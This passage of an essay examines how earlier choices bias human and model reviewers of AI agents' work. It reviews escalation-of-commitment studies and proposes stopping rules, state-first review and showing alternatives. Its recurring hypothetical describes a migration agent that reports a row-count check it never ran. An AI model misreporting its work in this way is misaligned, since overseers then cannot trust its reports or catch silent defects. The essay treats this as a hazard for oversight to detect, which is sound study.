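This could make the influence of earlier choices stronger or weaker. A long and ambiguous log makes it easier for people to find what they hope to find, so Dana might favour her script more than the students favoured their division. But in the investment exercise, everyone learned whether the earlier choice had gone well or badly before deciding what to do next. Reviewers who miss a silent defect don't know that anything has failed, so they might approve the next step regardless of who made the earlier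 choices.

People also supervise less closely as the work gets more complicated. In Anthropic's data on agents its customers had built, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The company says that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Overseers may also cut the evidence down to a manageable size themselves. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed skimmed the output, relied on test results and checked the plan instead of the log. They may have read no more than an investment case's worth of material. In the exercise, however, the researchers wrote the case and gave the same one to people who had made the first choice and people who had inherited it. An agent writes much of what its overseer reads, and Dana and Omar may look at different parts of it.

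### The nearest experiment with an AI agent

A direct test would vary who made an AI agent's earlier choices and then measure how people judge its next decision. No published experiment appears to have done this, but researchers have made a similar comparison with language models as the judges. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives a model a past decision and evidence against it, attributes the decision either to the model or to someone else, and asks whether the model intends to change it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) also studies escalation of commitment in models, but neither paper can show how a human overseer would decide.

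The closest study of people overseeing an agent is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025). It assigned 248 people to four groups, who used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Two groups could edit the plan, and two had to accept it. Within each pair, one group approved or corrected every action, and the other let the agent run. Participants said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce a correct result.

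The researchers counted a verdict as right if the person trusted something correct or distrusted something flawed. On average, being involved made almost no difference to how often people were right. In all four groups, they were right about the plan 50% or 51% of the time and about the execution 64% to 66% of the time. General ratings of trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups either. Editing sometimes did harm. The original plan for setting an alarm was perfect, but people who could edit it ended up with worse plans on average and were less often right about them.

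If editing a plan made people too fond of it, they should have been worse at spotting flaws than people who couldn't edit. Three of the six original plans were flawed. By a simple average of the published rates, people gave the right verdict on these tasks 16% of the time when they could edit the plan and 13% when they couldn't. However, people who couldn't edit the flawed plans already trusted them in about 87% of cases, so editing couldn't have raised trust much. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, and people may judge the plans of newer agents differently.

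The design differs from a test of authorship in other ways too. People who edited a plan often judged a different plan from the one everyone else judged. Nobody received a plan that another person had edited, so the study had no human predecessors. He and colleagues also asked whether people trusted the work, not whether the agent should continue with it. A person can distrust a plan and still decide to finish it, and research on escalation is mainly about that decision.

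## Ways to reduce the influence of earlier choices

A company could try to reduce path effects without knowing how large they are. This only makes sense if the measures have small downsides or are useful for other reasons, because they all take time and some remove information that an overseer needs.

### Replacing the decision-maker

The most obvious measure is to give the next decision to someone who didn't make the earlier one. Omar has no choice of his own to defend, so he should find it easier than Dana to drop the script. In the repeated investment exercise, people who inherited a failing investment gave it $1.42 million less than people who had chosen it.

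*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that escalation of commitment in commercial lending fell when bankers were monitored more closely and when someone else took over the decision. But some bankers resisted downgrading their borrowers' risk ratings and became more committed to those borrowers, which the paper calls "intervention avoidance". A downgrade signals that a loan is in trouble, so a banker who expects it to bring in supervisors or a replacement has a reason to delay it.

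A software company could create the same problem. If it takes a migration away from Dana whenever she reports something odd, she may stop reporting odd things. A safer rule would depend on something she can't influence, such as whether a request involves live payment records. The company would then send every such request to a colleague.

Other evidence on replacing decision-makers is mixed. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997), the study of bad loans mentioned earlier, followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted how much the banks set aside for loan losses, but the newcomers may have been protecting themselves rather than judging better. The replication of Staw's investment exercise tested specifically whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and its results were mixed.

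Replacement can also make decisions worse, because newcomers tend to abandon good projects. In the card game, authors' extra persistence gained them about 9 points on a good hand and lost them about 6 on a bad one, compared with hands started by the "Maximize" program. If b is the share of bad hands, replacing the author helps only when

6b > 9(1 − b), which means b > 0.6.

So replacement would be worthwhile if more than 60% of hands were bad. These figures apply to only two hands, but a company should similarly ask how many of its agents' projects are really failing when someone new takes over. It should also account for what is lost in the handover, since even good notes prevent only some of that loss.

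### Stopping rules

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to make people more responsive to evidence that a project is failing. Three worked best: setting minimum targets that trigger a change of policy if missed, judging people on how they decided rather than on the result, and making bad outcomes less threatening.

A minimum target is a stopping rule, and Dana can write one on Monday morning, before she has any work to defend. The rule has to depend on how much time each option still needs, because a rule based on time already spent brings back the influence she was trying to avoid. For example, she might write "switch to the vendor's tool if the script isn't finished after 30 hours". When she reaches that limit on Wednesday, the script needs 2 more hours, with a 10% chance of 40 hours of repairs, and the vendor's tool would take 8 hours. Continuing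 would take an expected 6 hours, so following her rule would waste an expected 2 hours.

A better rule would depend on the risk that remains. If p is the chance that the script corrupts the payment records, continuing is worthwhile when

2 + 40p < 8, which means p < 0.15.

Dana can't observe p directly, so she needs a sign that is easy to observe. In the company's earlier projects, the chance of corruption was 40% when the agent had reported a check that it never ran, and about 5% (4 of 85 runs) when it hadn't. A rule of switching if the agent has reported a check it didn't run therefore separates the runs worth continuing from the others.

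Limits on how many hours an agent can run are still useful because they contain the damage when nobody is watching, and because an unusually long run can be a sign of repeated errors.

The main drawback of a stopping rule is that circumstances can change after it is written. If the vendor's tool turned out to need only 4 hours, the threshold would fall from 15% to 5%, and Monday's rule would be slightly too lenient or too strict without anyone noticing. Dana might also write a generous rule because she already likes the script, so it would be sensible for Omar to write it or at least agree to it.

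### Judging the process instead of the result

People judged only on results have a reason to continue a failing project, since only a recovery can save their record. If a company judges them on how they decided, which psychologists call process accountability, they can stop the project and still be judged well. In Omar's case, the auditor would ask whether he compared the options and checked the agent's claims, and would ignore whether the payment records survived. This would also protect him from outcome bias.

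The evidence for accountability is now weak. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a single replication, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), and records it as failed. Their first experiment followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible and didn't reproduce the effects. In a second experiment, they made people more strongly accountable than the original study had. The replication didn't test minimum targets or less threatening outcomes.

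*Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that process accountability works by making people search for information in a less biased way, which takes time, so its effect should be stronger in the later stages of a failing project. If so, process accountability would do little for an overseer who answers a permission request in ten seconds. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) disputes that process accountability is always better than outcome accountability.

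A company may still want to judge overseers on their process, because that is fairer when they can't control the result. But overseers may then learn to produce the paperwork without doing the review. Omar could open the log, tick a box to say he had read it, and approve table seven as he would have anyway.

Making bad outcomes less threatening is simpler. The company could tell Dana that abandoning a script won't count against her, and mean it. That removes one reason to defend the script, but people may start more hopeless projects if doing so has no consequences either.

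### Looking at the present before the past

A company can also leave the same person in charge and change the order in which they see the evidence. In a state-first review, Omar would first see only the current tables and script, the remaining options, and what each option would require from now on. He would write down a provisional decision before opening the log. He could then change that decision only by naming something in the log that affects what will happen next. "The agent never compared the row counts" would qualify, but "we have already spent 30 hours" wouldn't.

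The case for this procedure rests mainly on the principle of separability, and the procedure has weaknesses. It can't help Dana much, because she already knows what happened on Monday. Even Omar can't look at the current state without learning something about the past, because he can see that six of the ten tables are finished. And once he has written "approve", he has made a provisional decision of his own, which he may defend against whatever he finds in the log.

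Omar might find it easier to revise an estimate than a verdict. He could write "10% chance of corruption, so 6 hours against 8" and leave the decision open until he has read the log. This would be slower than a single review, so it suits a few consequential approvals better than many routine ones.

### Showing the options the agent passed over

Reviewers who see only the path the agent took tend not to think of others. An approval screen could therefore show the main alternatives at each important choice. The closest evidence is the experiment in which people who saw several possible analyses moved less towards an extreme result than people who saw only one.

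For the duplicate customers, the screen might show that the agent kept the newest record and could have kept the oldest. It would be more useful for ordinary software to apply both rules to the test copy and list the customers whose results differ. If there were 4,000 duplicates and the rules gave different balances for 12 customers, Omar could look at those 12.

Someone has to decide which choices deserve this treatment, and a long list of trivial alternatives would make the important ones hard to find. If the agent writes the list, it may leave out the best alternative or include only poor ones, which would make its own choice look better than it was. The effort shown for each option must be counted from the present and include any work needed to undo the table conversions already made.

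### What a reviewer without the history would miss

Suppose the company uses all of these measures for table seven. The request goes to Omar because live payment tables always go to a second person. He provisionally favours the script, which has an expected time of 6 hours, against 8 for the vendor's tool. He then opens the log and finds Monday's false report about the row counts, so he raises the script's expected time to 18 hours. He switches to the vendor's tool, as the stopping rule also requires. Next month, the auditor credits him for checking the report.

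Omar would have approved the script if the company had hidden the log to keep him impartial. The log's value depends on how often it would change the decision. The table compares the total expected hours, excluding reading time, for three overseers who handle 100 similar runs, 15 of which contain a false report.

| Overseer | Vendor's tool takes 8 hours | Vendor's tool takes 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
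| Never sees the history | 600 (always approves) | 400 (always switches) |
| Uses the history only as evidence | 450 | 390 |
| Approves every time because of the hours spent | 600 | 600 |

When the vendor's tool takes 8 hours, the well-informed overseer switches to it in the 15 runs with a false report, which takes 120 hours in total. The other 85 runs take 2 hours each, and 4 of them need another 40 hours each for repairs, which adds up to 330 hours. The total of 450 hours is 150 fewer than an uninformed overseer would need, so the history saves 1.5 hours per approval, which would justify spending an hour reading it each time. Hiding the history can't help here even if the overseer is completely biased, because a biased overseer and an uninformed one both approve everything.

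When the tool takes 4 hours, the history saves only 6 minutes per approval. An overseer who approves every script because of the hours already spent would waste 200 hours compared with one who knows nothing about the past. Hiding the history could then be worthwhile, but the company would need to know beforehand that the log was unlikely to contain anything important, and often it won't know that. A state-first review is a reasonable compromise because Omar still gets to read the log.

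### A language model as investor, heir and adviser

A language model could review the request in Omar's place. It can read hundreds of log entries faster than he can open them, and it has no career to protect. Whether it would also ignore sunk costs seems to depend on the role it is given.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini model on several versions of the investment exercise, in a total of 6,500 trials. The table shows what the model did when the chosen division had performed badly.

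| Role given to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Investor who had chosen the division | Gave it $4.65 million of $20 million |
| New executive who inherited the choice | Gave it $5.18 million of $20 million |
| Adviser to an executive who wanted to reinvest | Supported reinvesting in 0 of 500 trials |
| Executive deciding with an assistant's advice | Escalated in 46% of trials |
| Two equal partners deciding together | Escalated in 99% of trials |
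| Executive with a personal stake in the division | Gave it 69% of $50 million |

As an investor, the model moved most of the money away from the failing division. It moved slightly more, by about half a million dollars, when it had made the earlier choice itself than when it had inherited it. In the 2025 replication, by contrast, people who had made the earlier choice gave the division more than people who had inherited it. Making the earlier choice may not explain the model's difference, because the prompt tied its continued employment to sound judgement only when it had made that choice.

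Other results from the same test make the adviser's seemingly perfect record hard to interpret. After bad results, the model supported a plan to move the money to the other division in only 12.6% of trials, so it may have opposed both plans. After good results, it supported moving money away from the recovering division in 86% of trials and reinvesting there in 6%. This contradicts its behaviour as an investor, when it gave a recovering division over $14 million of the $20 million.

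The figures for the partners need checking too. The paper gives the average share of money for one division as 46% when an executive decided with an assistant and 99% when two partners decided as equals. The groups were almost the same size, so the overall average should be about 73%, but the paper gives 49%. These figures are too inconsistent to establish that two models encourage each other to continue. Such an effect would matter because companies may add a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

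The executive with a personal stake had championed one division for over two decades. The prompt added a divorce, a child's college fees and stock options tied to the failing division. Someone in that position could gain from supporting the division even if they ignored sunk costs. The test also lacked a comparison with an executive who had the same stake but no history with the division. It therefore shows that a prompt can push the model towards a failing project, but it doesn't show that the executive's history caused the effect.

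All of these results come from one model, and running it 500 times doesn't show how other models would behave.

### A model with no sunk-cost effect

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave a different model, gpt-oss-120B, a choice between continuing and abandoning a project. Only some prompts mentioned money already invested. The sunk-cost effect is the difference between how often the model continued with and without that mention. Bose collected 160 responses in each of 12 conditions, which varied in whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the project was familiar or invented, and what personality the model was told to have.

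The effect was exactly zero in nine conditions and at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three. Bose compares this with an effect of roughly 35 points in people, but that figure comes from earlier research, and no people did this version of the task.

The prompts said that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which makes the comparison less striking. A model that follows this advice will abandon the project every time, however much it has already spent. Omar's decision is harder because nobody tells him which option is better. A fairer test would use cases where the remaining costs of the two options are nearly equal, since a small bias could then change the answer. However, Bose notes that an earlier study by Pagliaro also found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

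The results from o4-mini and gpt-oss-120B are compatible because the tasks tested different things. The investment exercise varied who had made the earlier choice and gave the model financial figures to interpret. Bose varied only whether money had been spent, and the prompt already included an interpretation of the prospects. The executive's prompt added personal incentives, which neither of the others had. A company that wants to know how a model would review migrations should test it on migrations, using the real log and a prompt that doesn't give the right answer.

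Such a model might still rely too much on the agent's path. In another of Bose's tests, gpt-oss-120B estimated quantities after seeing an arbitrary number. A score of 0 meant it ignored the number, and a score of 1 meant it adopted it. The median score was 0 for general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities, compared with about 0.49 in people. Adopting the number may be sensible when the model has no other information. But a model also doesn't know what a private database contains, so it might repeat the agent's row count unless it can count the rows itself.

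### A character's past and a reviewer's instructions

A log also records how the agent has behaved, and a description of past behaviour can change what a model chooses even when that behaviour is irrelevant to the choice. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked eight small open models to choose on behalf of a character. In one case the character, Alex, has received €30 by mistake and can return all of it, half or none. Before the choice, the prompt described something good, neutral or bad that the character had done in an unrelated situation.

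The models were generally more likely to choose the most moral option after a good history than after a bad one. The difference ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percentage points and was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. The largest difference, for Gemma 2 9B, had a 95% interval of 6.8 to 24.6 points.

This looks like a path effect because the decision and the options stayed the same. The models may partly have been playing their role well, since a model told to be Alex can reasonably infer from a kind act that Alex is kind. But in three models, choices also changed when the history belonged to a different named person, which role-playing can't explain. These models were choosing for a character rather than reviewing someone's work, so it is uncertain whether good behavior early in a log would make a model reviewer more lenient about a later step. A company could test this by giving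 the reviewer the same request with different irrelevant histories.

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant history can backfire. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions meant to reduce bias in three older models. The instructions lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a group of judgement biases that includes sunk cost and anchoring, though that figure is for the whole group, not for sunk cost alone. They worked much better against the models' habit of picking whichever answer came first, which the models did 78% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. Because of this habit, a company that has a model review a list of alternatives to the agent's choice should shuffle the list and check that the verdict stays the same.

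Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that language models can judge their own earlier actions more leniently than the same actions presented as another's, so the company shouldn't rely on the migration agent to approve its own script.

### Which measures have been tested with AI agents

Among the measures for human overseers, showing alternatives has the most direct support from work with AI agents, but the experiment measured what people concluded from an agent's data analysis, not whether they approved its next step. The evidence for replacing the decision-maker, setting minimum targets and judging the process comes from research on bank lending and management, and the evidence for judging the process failed to replicate. State-first review is an inference from research on other decisions.

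The studies of language models did test AI systems, but mostly in the role of investors or fictional characters. They give a company reason to test a model reviewer before trusting it, instead of assuming that it will be more impartial than Omar.
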